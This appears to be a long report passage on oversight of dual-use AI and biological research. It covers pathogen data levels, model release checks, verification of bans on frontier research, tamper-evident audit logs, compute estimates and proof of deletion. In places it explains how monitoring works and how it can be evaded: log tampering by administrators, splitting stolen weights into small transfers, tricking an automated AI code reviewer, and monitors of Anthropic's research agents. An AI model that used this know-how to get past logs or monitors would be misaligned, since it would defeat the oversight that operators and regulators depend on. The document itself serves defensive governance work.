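*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to how much each type of data would be likely to add to the dangerous capabilities of an AI model trained on it. The levels are unrelated to the similarly named biosafety levels for laboratories. Each higher level adds to the controls of the level below it.

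| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Technical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants) | Managed | Provenance records and audit logs, logging of intent, detection of unusual behaviour, download limits, risk scores |
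| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited users | Hardware keys, watermarks, detection of unusual behaviour across institutions |
| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of the use | A TRE with hardware-protected computing, decoy data, checks on typing patterns, risk scores in real time |
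| BDL-4 | Enhanced transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand | A TRE with provenance recording, facial recognition, joint monitoring models that leave each institution's data in place |

Kestrel-V's antibody measurements would probably fall under BDL-3 or BDL-4, depending on the virus family and whether any variants evade immunity better than known natural types. A card that described them as "antibody measurements for viral protein variants" would be accurate, but the committee would also need the card to give the virus family and the trait measured to choose between the two levels. The public sequences would face no new controls because the framework covers only newly created data. New sequences of the same kind would be BDL-1.

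Under the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, the lead investigator would classify the data before collecting any. A committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the most worrying types of experiment itself. The rules would bind all scientists, unlike American dual-use policy, which has mainly bound those with government grants. The proposal would also lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a significant outbreak, when fast sharing matters most.

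They criticise earlier dual-use policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague. But their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They call the levels preliminary and expect the board to turn them into objective rules that name virus families, data types and quantities. Until those rules exist, two committees could easily place the Kestrel-V data at different levels.

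Under the framework, audit logs start at BDL-1 and would carry cryptographic signatures against tampering. Officials could use them to check compliance or trace a leak. Researchers who deposit data in a TRE would provide a provenance statement and note any biosecurity concerns they have identified.

The model card has the most unusual role here because the TRE would supply it to set conditions in advance, whereas an ordinary card describes what a developer chose to do. It would specify prohibited uses of the data, safety tests to complete before a model leaves, and safeguards that developers must agree to apply afterwards. A reviewer at the release stage could then check each condition and look for the test reports.

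Bloomfield and colleagues identify several practical obstacles. Logging works only if it covers every tool and storage system, and people often resist it because they expect extra administration. Software for detecting unusual behaviour lacks good baselines for normal behaviour, so it may raise false alarms. Hardware-protected computing is scarce and costly for academics, and keeping data hidden throughout a whole research process may be impossible.

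Trusted research environments (TREs) are expensive to run, especially if they need secure computing on the scale of AI training. Existing TREs have shown that the approach works for analysing health records, but not that it works for large training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want Congress to pay for a shared platform that small laboratories could use.

The assumption that a virus's genetic sequence is a poor guide to its behaviour may prove a bigger problem than any of these. Because of it, the levels treat laboratory measurements of that behaviour as more dangerous than the sequence alone. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements. If that becomes common, BDL-1 will be too lenient, and a correctly classified dataset could still have the wrong controls.

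### Permission to run

The operator of the computing environment then decides whether the job may start. Trusted research environments (TREs) have traditionally had little procedure for this decision. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* explains that TREs give researchers largely unrestricted freedom inside and apply limits when a model is about to leave. Applying limits at that point makes sense for privacy, since an outsider can learn nothing from a model that stays inside. It is rather late for dual-use review, because the group has already used its computing time and the capability exists.

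Some operators have begun to ask earlier in a project. The Health Informatics Centre (HIC) in Dundee may have researchers complete a triage form at the start, according to its *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. HIC also examines models that researchers want to bring in. Its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* requires some assurance that any data inside such a model is allowed to be there. This can be an existing agreement, a demonstration that the model contains no data on individuals, or just a formal statement to that effect.

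Kestrel-V would start from a model of this kind, so its reviewer would read a card written by another group. Suppose the project uses Evo 2, a language model trained on genomes instead of text. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. A card recording this would be accurate and informative, because the exclusion changed what the model could do. Bloomfield and colleagues report that Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. The protein model ESM3 likewise did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its training data excluded viral proteins.

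Some of the same researchers then fine-tuned Evo 2 (trained the finished model further) on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The new version was better than the original at predicting viral sequences that the researchers had held back, and at predicting which variants of SARS-CoV-2 escape immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues call the evidence early. The results show better prediction, but they do not establish that the model could design a working virus or that it regained everything it would have learned from a full training set.

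An accurate card for Evo 2 can thus show what its developers put into the base model, but it provides little information about models that other people derive from it. The card is almost irrelevant to Kestrel-V, because that project consists of adding the kind of data that Evo 2's developers removed. The reviewer needs the dataset card for the new data, a plan for the fine-tuning, and a commitment to test the resulting model. A careful group would name the base model and the added data on Kestrel-V's own card, but someone who fine-tunes a model in private does not have to write one.

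A reviewer would have even less to rely on with the original Kestrel, because its screening for viral sequences was only partial. But its developers disclosed that they had not tested it on viral proteins, so the reviewer would at least know which test to ask for.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controls on the data would help here too, because a person who cannot get hazardous data cannot fine-tune a model on it. This argument is good for the antibody measurements but weaker for sequences already in public databases, which their framework would leave unrestricted.

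If the system records file access, the operator can compare the log with the plan once the job is running to check whether the project's accounts have opened only the approved files. Where the American policy applies, investigators must keep assessing their work. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. A log could help establish when the work reached that point, but someone with the right expertise would have to recognise it.

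The secure environment may also have too little computing power. In a self-assessment dated July 2026, Eastern England SDE (2026), a TRE for health data, gave itself zero for access to high-performance or other scalable computing, which it described as a future aspiration. It can provide GPUs to projects case by case. If Kestrel-V needed a large cluster, the hospital would have to let its measurements move to another operator, and the reviewer would have two sets of logs to read.

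### Release of the model

A person can read a table of averages before it leaves a TRE and check whether any group is small enough to identify somebody. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a guide for output checkers, points out that nobody can check a trained model's numbers this way, and that the TRE has no control over how the model is used once it is outside.

Eastern England SDE (2026) published a procedure for such models in March, the *Researcher Model Disclosure Control SOP*, which relies on a set of tools called SACRO-ML. While the researchers develop the model, the SafeModel tool warns them about risky choices, such as settings that make the model more likely to memorise its training data, and produces a report for the reviewers. The researchers document the model's purpose and how they trained it, then hand over the required files. The Attacks tool simulates attempts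 to extract private information from the finished model. The output checkers use the results to decide whether to release the model, send it back for revision or refuse.

One common test is a membership inference attack, in which the tester tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Most models give more confident answers on examples they trained on than on new ones, and the tester looks for that difference. In Kestrel-V's case, a successful attack would reveal that a named person was among the 900 patients.

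The researchers' documents help the checkers decide what to test. HIC suggests that researchers keep a description of the training data, along with the scripts that prepared it, the assumptions behind each variable, and an account of whether anyone could reverse the aggregation. These records are more detailed than most of what a public dataset card contains. HIC assesses how likely a model is to contain data on individuals, without expecting definite proof, and reserves the right to refuse release.

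The practice is still new, and Eastern England SDE's self-assessment describes its use of SACRO-ML as a pilot. Two members of a data team separate from the project check each output. But the SDE gave itself only a partial score for its policy on files that nobody can check by hand. It does not ban exporting these files, though it will "heavily" challenge the need to do so.

Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, try to spread the work over the whole project. Their framework has 28 statements in six phases, from design to release, and assigns each statement to a named role. It also sorts projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the severity of a leak, so a low-risk model does not need the full set of tests.

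All these checks concern privacy, so Kestrel-V could pass every one and still be useful to someone looking for a virus that escapes immunity. A model that has learned general rules about antibodies, instead of memorising individual patients, will tend to do well in a privacy test, but those rules are what a misuser would want. The output checkers' report therefore covers only the hospital's concern about privacy. To assess the risk of misuse, a reviewer needs tests of what the model can do with viral proteins, and a biologist to interpret them.

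Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding biosecurity screening to output checks and barring the export of raw weights from models trained on highly hazardous data. Vaccine designers might still be able to use Kestrel-V without receiving a copy. One safeguard that Crespi-Boixader and colleagues list is a secure query system, which lets outsiders send questions to a model without downloading it. The operator could then log the queries, which it cannot do once users have downloaded the model.

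### Closure

When the project ends, the hospital must decide whether the group has met its obligations. It would compare the teardown record with the terms agreed at the start and with the log of everything that left the environment. Eastern England SDE agrees a retention period when a project begins and reviews it at the end, which gives the reviewer a date to check against. It says its system logs can verify deletion, but it scores itself as only partly meeting the recommendation to provide proof. It had also not yet set up end-of-project notifications at the time of the assessment.

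For Kestrel-V, the hospital would need to ask about the saved versions of the model and the final weights as well as the measurements. Training usually produces a series of saved versions, some of which may never have gone through an output check, and the final weights retain part of what the model learned from the data. A teardown record that lists only the deleted measurements would leave out what a dual-use reviewer cares about most. If the group released the model, closing the project cannot undo the release, so the record should identify the version released, the recipients and the conditions they accepted. Whether such a record is enough to show that anything has been deleted is a separate problem.

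### Records for a ban on frontier research

The five decisions suit a group that wants approval and has reason to cooperate. Reviewers would have a harder task if governments agreed to halt some AI research but did not trust each other to comply. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) considers how to check compliance in that case. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from a draft agreement meant to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. The paper lists 28 verification mechanisms but does not settle exactly which research the agreement would ban.

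The proposals for records mostly concern organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. These organisations would register their research plans in advance and submit results before publication. They would also keep meeting notes, code changes and records of computing jobs, and hand over selected items on request. Alternatively, they could keep a cryptographically signed ledger of their code for later audit. Perhaps five or more employees from different divisions would periodically sign a statement that no banned research was going on. On monitored clusters, inspectors would check training code for new methods and might also review logs of the training data. Many of the other mechanisms, such as whistleblowing, intelligence gathering and sting operations, have little to do with documents.

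Scher thinks signed statements take little effort but would not stop a highly competent adversary. Keeping records for inspection is easier to accept than having auditors on site, but it gives weaker evidence. Registering plans would mainly prevent accidental violations, though it would also make it harder for deliberate violators to plead ignorance. For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated review of code and of what people use AI models to do. For secret projects, whistleblowers and intelligence would probably work best, because no one would file records for a data centre hidden from inspectors.

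The main objection, which Scher also raises, is the effect on legitimate researchers. Without adequate safeguards, the same mechanisms could be used to repress political opponents, suppress lawful research or carry out excessive surveillance, and they could leak secrets. Even well-meaning officials could damage permitted work by applying the rules badly. The burden would fall most heavily on people whose lawful research resembles the banned kind, because the proposal treats them as high-risk. They would have to show unpublished ideas to inspectors, who might include representatives of rival countries.

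Scher proposes automating the review so that software reads the code and reports only possible violations to a human. This would expose less of the code to people, but inspectors would then have to make sure that the right review ran every time and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

The burden would also be hard to confine to a few large companies. Scher cites Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations took less computing power than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide, or around 10²¹ FLOP in total. The original Kestrel used about twelve times that many operations, so a threshold low enough to catch the experiments behind those innovations would also cover a university group working on heat-resistant enzymes.

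## What an audit log can and cannot prove

Reviewers at nearly every stage compare what somebody wrote with the cluster's logs, and inspectors policing a ban on research would do the same. If the log has gaps or somebody has altered it, the comparison can mislead them. Which log they have also matters, because a cluster can produce at least six kinds. The questions in this table concern Kestrel, the invented protein model, and the measurements that Aldane Enzymes lent to the project.

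| Log | Typical entry | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | Account, time, network address | Which account was on the machine, and from where? | Who was at the keyboard? |
| Job scheduler | Account, project, start, end, number of GPUs | How much computing time did the project get? | What did the program calculate? |
| File access | Account, file, action, result | Which accounts opened or copied the Aldane measurements? | What did they do with the contents? |
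| Network | Source, destination, time, number of bytes | Did a large transfer leave the cluster, and where did it go? | What was in it, if the sender encrypted it? |
| Accelerator use | Load, memory and power of each GPU, every few seconds | Were the GPUs busy while the project held them? | Which model were they training? |
| Experiment tracking | Settings, code version, dataset name, test scores | What did the researchers record about each run? | Are the names and notes accurate? |

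The operator's software normally writes the first five, but the research group usually runs the experiment tracker itself and can often edit or delete its entries. An entry that names the training data as "Kestrel-Seqs, version 3" is therefore closer to a line on a model card than to a login record.

The logs are most useful in combination. When the account "mlind" copied Kestrel's weights on 24 March, the file-access log would have recorded the file, and the network log would have recorded 12 GB going out. Kestrel's three billion parameters take up 12 GB at four bytes each, so the transfer size would strongly suggest that the weights had been copied even if the file-access log were missing. Transfer size would not reveal a copy of the Aldane data, because a table of 12,400 measurements is probably a few megabytes and would not stand out from ordinary traffic.

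### Hash chains and Merkle trees

An administrator who can write to a log can usually edit it too. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, consider it impractical to stop an untrusted operator from altering or destroying records it holds, so they try to make any alteration detectable.

The basic tool is a hash function, which converts data of any length into a short value of fixed length, often 32 bytes. The same data always produce the same hash, and changing one character produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the latest entry and the hash before it:

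hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of what AI agents did, traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping.

Suppose the line about the copied weights is entry 4 and the log has since grown to 1,000 entries. An administrator who wants to hide the transfer deletes the line. Entry 5 now follows entry 3, so the stored h₅ no longer matches, and anyone who recomputes the chain will notice. But the administrator can also recompute and replace the 996 later hashes in a fraction of a second, and the altered log will then pass the same check.

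The deception fails if someone else already holds the old h₁₀₀₀, because the new chain ends in a different value and the administrator cannot construct a false history that ends in the old one. Aldane could protect itself by keeping a copy of the old value, which is 32 bytes long. The mismatch would prove that the log had changed, but it would not recover the deleted line.

Checking a long chain is laborious, because connecting an old entry to the latest hash means working through everything since. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach put the data needed to prove that one randomly chosen event was there at about 800 MB. Their own design needed 3 KB. It builds on the Merkle tree, in which the software hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. For Kestrel's four log entries, the tree looks like this:

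```
          root
         /    \
        p      q
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
      e1  e2 e3  e4
```

Here a, b, c and d are the hashes of entries e1 to e4, p is the hash of a and b together, q is the hash of c and d together, and the root is the hash of p and q together. To prove to Aldane that e4 is in the log, the operator sends e4 and two hashes, c and p. Aldane hashes e4 to get d, hashes c and d together to get q, and hashes p and q together to get the root. If the result matches the root that Aldane already holds, e4 was in the log when the operator issued that root. Aldane does not need to see the other three entries.

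Doubling the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof. Starting from one entry, twenty doublings give 1,048,576 entries, so the proof for a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The operator can also prove that today's log begins with exactly the entries that were in yesterday's. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies this consistency proof for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The proof takes at most 21 hashes for a log of a million entries. The design also adds one byte before hashing an entry and a different byte before hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off an internal node of the tree as an entry.

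None of this needs much computing power. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype processed 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or a million in under ten minutes. It reached 10,500 a second when it offloaded the digital signatures to other hardware.

### Someone outside must hold the latest hash

Crosby and Wallach assume the log's operator is completely untrusted and at least one outside auditor is honest. If the operator knows nobody will check a particular entry or root, it can alter it without being detected, so a log that nobody audits is not tamper-evident, even if its cryptography is sound.

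Many commercial systems fall short of this. Amazon's CloudTrail, for instance, adds hashes to cloud customers' logs, but *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the customer still has to trust Amazon, which doesn't help when Amazon is a party to the dispute. A university cluster has the same weakness when one of its own administrators is suspected of taking the weights.

The protection also depends on how often the cluster sends its root to Aldane. If the cluster sent it every midnight, an administrator would have had a little over seven hours after the 16:42 transfer to remove the line before anyone outside held a hash that covered it. Sending the root every minute would reduce that window to at most a minute, and a year of roots at 32 bytes each would take up about 17 MB.

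An operator could also keep two logs, one for Aldane and one for the funder. Each would pass every test, and the two parties would discover this only by comparing roots. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their specification does not solve this problem, so they say users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Newer designs have other parties check the log. In *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the internet's main standards body, these parties also add their signatures, and some may keep a full copy. A research cluster could ask another university to do this.

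The outside copy also detects truncation, in which an attacker deletes the newest entries and leaves a shorter but otherwise valid log. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) analyses truncation, the replay of old entries and the injection of false ones, assuming the root is stored securely.

Most outsiders will never do more than spot checks. Google distinguishes checks that any user can run efficiently from full audits, which require downloading the entire dataset. It expects only a few dedicated auditors to carry out full audits.

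Operators normally sign each root so that they cannot later disown it. Digital signatures may become insecure sooner than hashes. *AI #197*, by thezvi, reported that in December 2026 the American government and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Even if someone learned to forge an operator's old signatures, a dated copy of the root in Aldane's own files would still be good evidence.

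### Integrity, completeness, attribution and meaning

An audit log has integrity if nobody changed its entries after the system recorded them. Cryptography supports integrity very well, as long as whoever holds the root is honest. But the reviewer looking into Kestrel also wants to know whether the log contains every relevant event (completeness), whether the owner of an account was the person using it (attribution), and what the work was for (meaning).

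A consistency proof rules out the removal of any entry covered by a root that an outsider already holds. It provides no evidence about events that were never logged. An operator may not have set the system to record them, the logging service may have crashed, or someone with direct access to the disks may have bypassed it. The log's single entry for copying Kestrel's weights therefore doesn't prove that only one copy was made.

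Certificate Transparency addresses part of this problem by making unlogged certificates useless, since its designers intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that is missing from the logs. A cluster could do something similar by releasing a file only after the log returns a receipt. The log must save the entry to disk before it issues the receipt, because a crash can erase an entry that the software has acknowledged but not yet saved. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) presents a logging system that makes this guarantee explicit for each request and measures the overhead it adds. An administrator who can read the disks directly could still bypass this procedure.

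Auditors usually look for gaps by comparing logs from separate systems. If the accelerator log shows 16 GPUs at full power all night and the scheduler log shows no job on them, one of the logs is incomplete. A system can also write a placeholder entry at regular intervals, such as once a minute, so that missing entries reveal an interruption.

Attributing an action to a person is harder. Kestrel's log records that the account "tvane" tried to read the Aldane measurements at 02:14 on 11 March. That could have been the account's owner, a colleague who knew the password, an intruder, or an automated script with a mistyped folder name. A digital signature narrows the possibilities to whoever could use a particular key. Keeping the key on a physical device narrows them further, since someone else would have had to borrow or steal the device. Identifying the person still takes other evidence, such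 as the login address or an interview.

An AI agent working under a researcher's account leaves log entries in the researcher's name. *Right to History* (2026) describes a system that records agents' actions in a Merkle tree, while *NovaFabric* seals a complete agent session with a signature and a trusted timestamp. Investigators can use such records to separate the agent's actions from the researcher's. The organisation still has to decide in advance which person is responsible for the agent.

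Cryptography helps least in establishing what logged events mean, such as what the recipient of Kestrel's weights intended to do with them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose asking users of some pathogen data to log their intentions, but a hash preserves a false statement just as reliably as a true one. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user can insert garbage into a log.

An audit log can, however, establish the date of a statement. If Kestrel's developers recorded their reason for leaving unlabelled sequences unscreened in November 2025, and an outsider received the log's root that day, a reviewer would know that the developers had not invented the reason after the second laboratory appeared. This makes the log considerably more useful as evidence than a document that a team writes after an audit has begun.

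### Estimating a training run from scheduler records

Scheduler records can support a fairly precise inference about the size of a training run. An accelerator is a GPU or similar chip, and utilisation is the share of its peak speed that the program achieves:

FLOP = accelerator-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

At 40% utilisation, one million accelerator-hours on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit arithmetic, provide 1,000,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the same total as for the largest British award. The table shows how many hours a run would need at this rate to reach each current legal threshold.

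| Threshold in FLOP | Rule | Accelerator-hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU guideline for general-purpose models | 69,000 |
| 10²⁵ | EU presumption of systemic risk | 6.9 million |
| 10²⁶ | California; New York from January 2027 | 69 million |

Of the figures needed to estimate total compute, the scheduler supplies only the hours. The chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and on an H100 it roughly doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Utilisation varies with the program and falls when jobs crash or wait for data, so the accelerator log is a better guide to it than a general assumption. Utilisation between 20% and 60% would put the total for the same million hours between 0.7 and 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

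The records are better for ruling out a large run than for establishing one. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a million hours on these chips can produce at most 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or about 7.2 × 10²⁴ with 8-bit numbers. Both are below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so an inspector with a complete scheduler log could rule out a run above the threshold on that cluster without knowing anything about the program. The developer might also have trained the same model elsewhere.

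The hours in an audit log may not all belong to one model. As Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, researchers also use computing power to find out which of their ideas work. A scheduler may record a month of small experiments under the same project as the final run, so somebody has to decide which jobs count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pre-training, the main training run, accounted for 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Developers now rely more on other steps, such as generating synthetic data or training a model to reason, and regulatory frameworks often leave out the compute these steps use.

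Even a correct compute total does not reveal what data a model was trained on or what the model is for. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 40 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and so does one with 12 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. The tokens could come from web pages, computer code or viral genomes. The chips do the same multiplications whether the model is meant to design enzymes or to look for viruses that can escape immunity.

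Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, partly because it correlates with capability. That correlation now looks less dependable as a basis for a fixed threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used under 10²⁶ operations. The count also covers the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

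Outsiders had generally guessed too high. In a reply to that post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov roughly halved an earlier estimate of the computing hardware behind one group of Claude models after changing its assumptions about number format, utilisation and the amount of training text per parameter. Nesov also pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶. Scheduler records would settle much of the uncertainty about compute, but the public has only the company's statement.

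Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the same day that relying on 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (IT之家), the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June. A lower threshold means more records to check. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

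### The costs of logging

A login log also records when people work and where they are, and a file-access log records what they read, so an employer could use both to watch its staff. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, share Scher's concern about government surveillance, in this case through monitoring built into AI chips. Keeping logs for longer helps investigators, but it also gives more information to anyone who wants to misuse them.

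The usual response is to restrict access, so that the operator keeps the full log and gives each outsider only the entries it needs. Aldane would receive just the entries about its own file, each with a 640-byte proof, but the operator might leave some out. Crosby and Wallach address this by attaching labels to the tree, such as "contains an entry about the Aldane file", which the hashes also cover. The operator then has to open every branch with that label and prove that any branch it skips lacks it. Aldane would know that it had every matching entry in the log, provided the system had labelled the entries correctly.

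The same labels let an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. A cluster could then erase personal details after a year without breaking the tree. The remaining hash of a short, predictable entry may still be a privacy risk, since someone could guess the entry and check the guess against the hash. Adding a random value to each entry before hashing it, and deleting that value along with the entry, prevents this.

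Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, suggests that it may be possible to have both privacy and oversight. Software running in a hardware-protected area of a processor could apply safety filters and audit logging to every request without staff reading users' conversations. This depends on the protection being sound, and Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that outsiders cannot adequately audit the hardware.

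Companies have a stronger objection than individuals to disclosing logs in one respect, because their logs contain research secrets. A competitor could learn from a scheduler log how large a model is, how many experiments failed, and which ideas the company kept funding. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing even a rough total carried a competitive disadvantage.

A trusted outsider can read the secret material and publish only conclusions, but the public then has less to check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, did this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR still had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted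 material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

Narrower questions can sometimes be answered without revealing confidential information. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that could prove that a model took less than a given amount of computing without revealing the exact figure. That would be enough for a regulator applying a threshold, but a dual-use reviewer would need more information.

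Storage is the weakest of the objections. If Isambard-AI, the larger British research cluster, recorded the state of each of its 5,448 GPUs every five seconds, it would accumulate about 34 billion entries a year, or 7 TB at an assumed 200 bytes per entry. That is small for a machine built to train AI models. Logging file access can be a bigger problem, because a training run may read millions of small files repeatedly, and recording every read can slow the storage system. A reviewer would usually need only one entry for each job and dataset.

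Finding the entries that matter is much harder. Nobody reads 34 billion lines, and few reviewers would get through a million. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers the monitoring of the company's own AI agents, gives some idea of the scale. Anthropic had more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Automated monitors examined over a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. A separate monitor checks records afterwards and flags one or two in every thousand for further analysis.

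If software flags 0.1 to 0.2 percent of records, a million records would produce 1,000 to 2,000 alerts, and most of them could well be false. Suppose ten of the million records show real problems, and the software catches nine of them but also wrongly flags one harmless record in a thousand. Staff would have to examine about 1,009 alerts to find the nine real problems. A paid team can do that, but bored reviewers tend to start dismissing alerts.

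Random sampling takes less work and is good at catching repeated violations. If a group broke an access rule 300 times, a reviewer who checked a random 1% of all entries would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. The chance falls to 1% for a theft that appears as a single log entry, as the copying of Kestrel's weights did.

Simple rules can be better for rare, serious events. An alert on any transfer above 5 GB from a project that holds borrowed data would have drawn attention to Kestrel on 24 March, five weeks before the project closed, when an administrator could still have phoned the group to ask about it. A careful thief could get around the rule by sending the weights in small pieces over several weeks, so the operator would also need to check each project's total transfers over time.

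## What a teardown record can and cannot prove

If nobody phoned the Kestrel group in March, the next natural time to ask about the transfer was when the project closed on 30 April. Whether anybody would have asked then depends on the closing procedure. The Alan Turing Institute's termination form probably would not have prompted the question, since its instructions list no project detail except the name.

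The teardown that follows leaves the data in place. Operating staff at the Alan Turing Institute delete only inactive users, so the account of someone who also works on another project would presumably remain too. "Teardown" can therefore refer to at least five different acts, and evidence of one does not show that the others happened.

| Act | Evidence it can leave | What may survive it |
|---|---|---|
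| Closing the machines | Deployment log; machines that no longer respond | Files on separate or shared storage |
| Revoking accounts | Account list; refused logins | Accounts on other projects; files users already downloaded |
| Deleting the working data | Log of the deletion job; failed attempts to open the file | Backups; old contents still on the disk |
| Deleting backups | Backup catalogue, once the expiry date has passed | Replicas at another site or with a cloud provider |
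| Accounting for exported copies | Transfer log, compared with a signed list of recipients | Copies the recipients made; transfers that nobody logged |

The invented teardown record for Kestrel touches on all five, which is more than the Turing form requires, but its line on backups is only a forecast. The signatories stated on 30 April that the backups would expire on 30 May. Somebody would have to check in June that they had, when the project no longer had any staff.

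### Deletion under SATRE

In version 1.0 of SATRE, the British specification for trusted research environments (TREs), *Data management* makes a deletion policy mandatory but only recommends having a method of proving deletion. According to the guidance, the policy should explain when the operator will keep or delete data, and sensitive data should be deleted, "including all backups", once nobody needs them. The guidance notes that data owners may want a certificate, but it does not define what would count as proof.

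Version 2.0 of SATRE, released in June 2026, added 23 statements on linking TREs together, and DARE UK reports that the developers also reviewed the older statements. The statement on proof of deletion seems unchanged. It still reads "You should have a method of providing proof of deletion/removal of files", and is still classed as recommended.

A TRE can therefore meet every mandatory statement on deletion and still have only a policy document to send to a worried data owner. Eastern England SDE gave itself a partial score for proof of deletion, which is recommended rather than mandatory.

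The mandatory inventory is more useful to an auditor. SATRE requires an operator to record what data it holds, and the guidance suggests including the source, the owner, the projects that use the data and the date when it should no longer be needed. The operator must also keep details of past datasets. An auditor can compare this inventory with the teardown record and look for datasets missing from the record. SATRE only recommends logging who opened which dataset, which could help to trace further copies. It also recommends, but does not require, backups and replicas in several locations, which protect against accidents but leave the operator with more copies to track down at teardown. SATRE's *Data Deletion* defines deletion as removal from the TRE, so the definition does not cover a file that left through an approved export.

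### Overwriting, destroying keys and destroying disks

When a user deletes a file, most systems remove only the entry that points to it and mark the space as free. The contents stay on the disk until new data overwrites them. NIST's guidance on media sanitisation is about making the contents unrecoverable. According to NIST's announcement, the 2025 edition, by Ramaswamy Chandramouli and Eric Hibbard, leaves most technical detail to outside standards and focuses on how an organisation should run its sanitisation programme. Their public draft of July 2025 described three methods.

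Clearing is the mildest method. It usually means overwriting every part of the disk that a user can reach. This defeats simple recovery tools, but flash drives keep spare capacity that users cannot reach. In the draft's example, a drive with 1,024 GB of physical storage offers the user 900 GB, and old data may still be in the other 124 GB. Repeating the process adds little, and the draft advises against the old practice of overwriting up to 39 times. The software then produces a completion report that lists any errors.

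Purging is meant to make data unrecoverable even by a state-of-the-art laboratory while keeping the drive potentially usable. The operator can send the drive a built-in command that wipes areas users cannot reach, though this means trusting the manufacturer to have implemented it properly. If the drive encrypts everything, the operator can instead destroy the encryption key, a method called cryptographic erase. This takes a fraction of a second and leaves only unreadable data. It works only if encryption was on before the first sensitive file was written and if every copy of the key is gone, including any in a backup. Because the encrypted data stay on the drive, inspecting them cannot confirm the erasure. The evidence has to come from key-management records and proof that encryption was on from the start.

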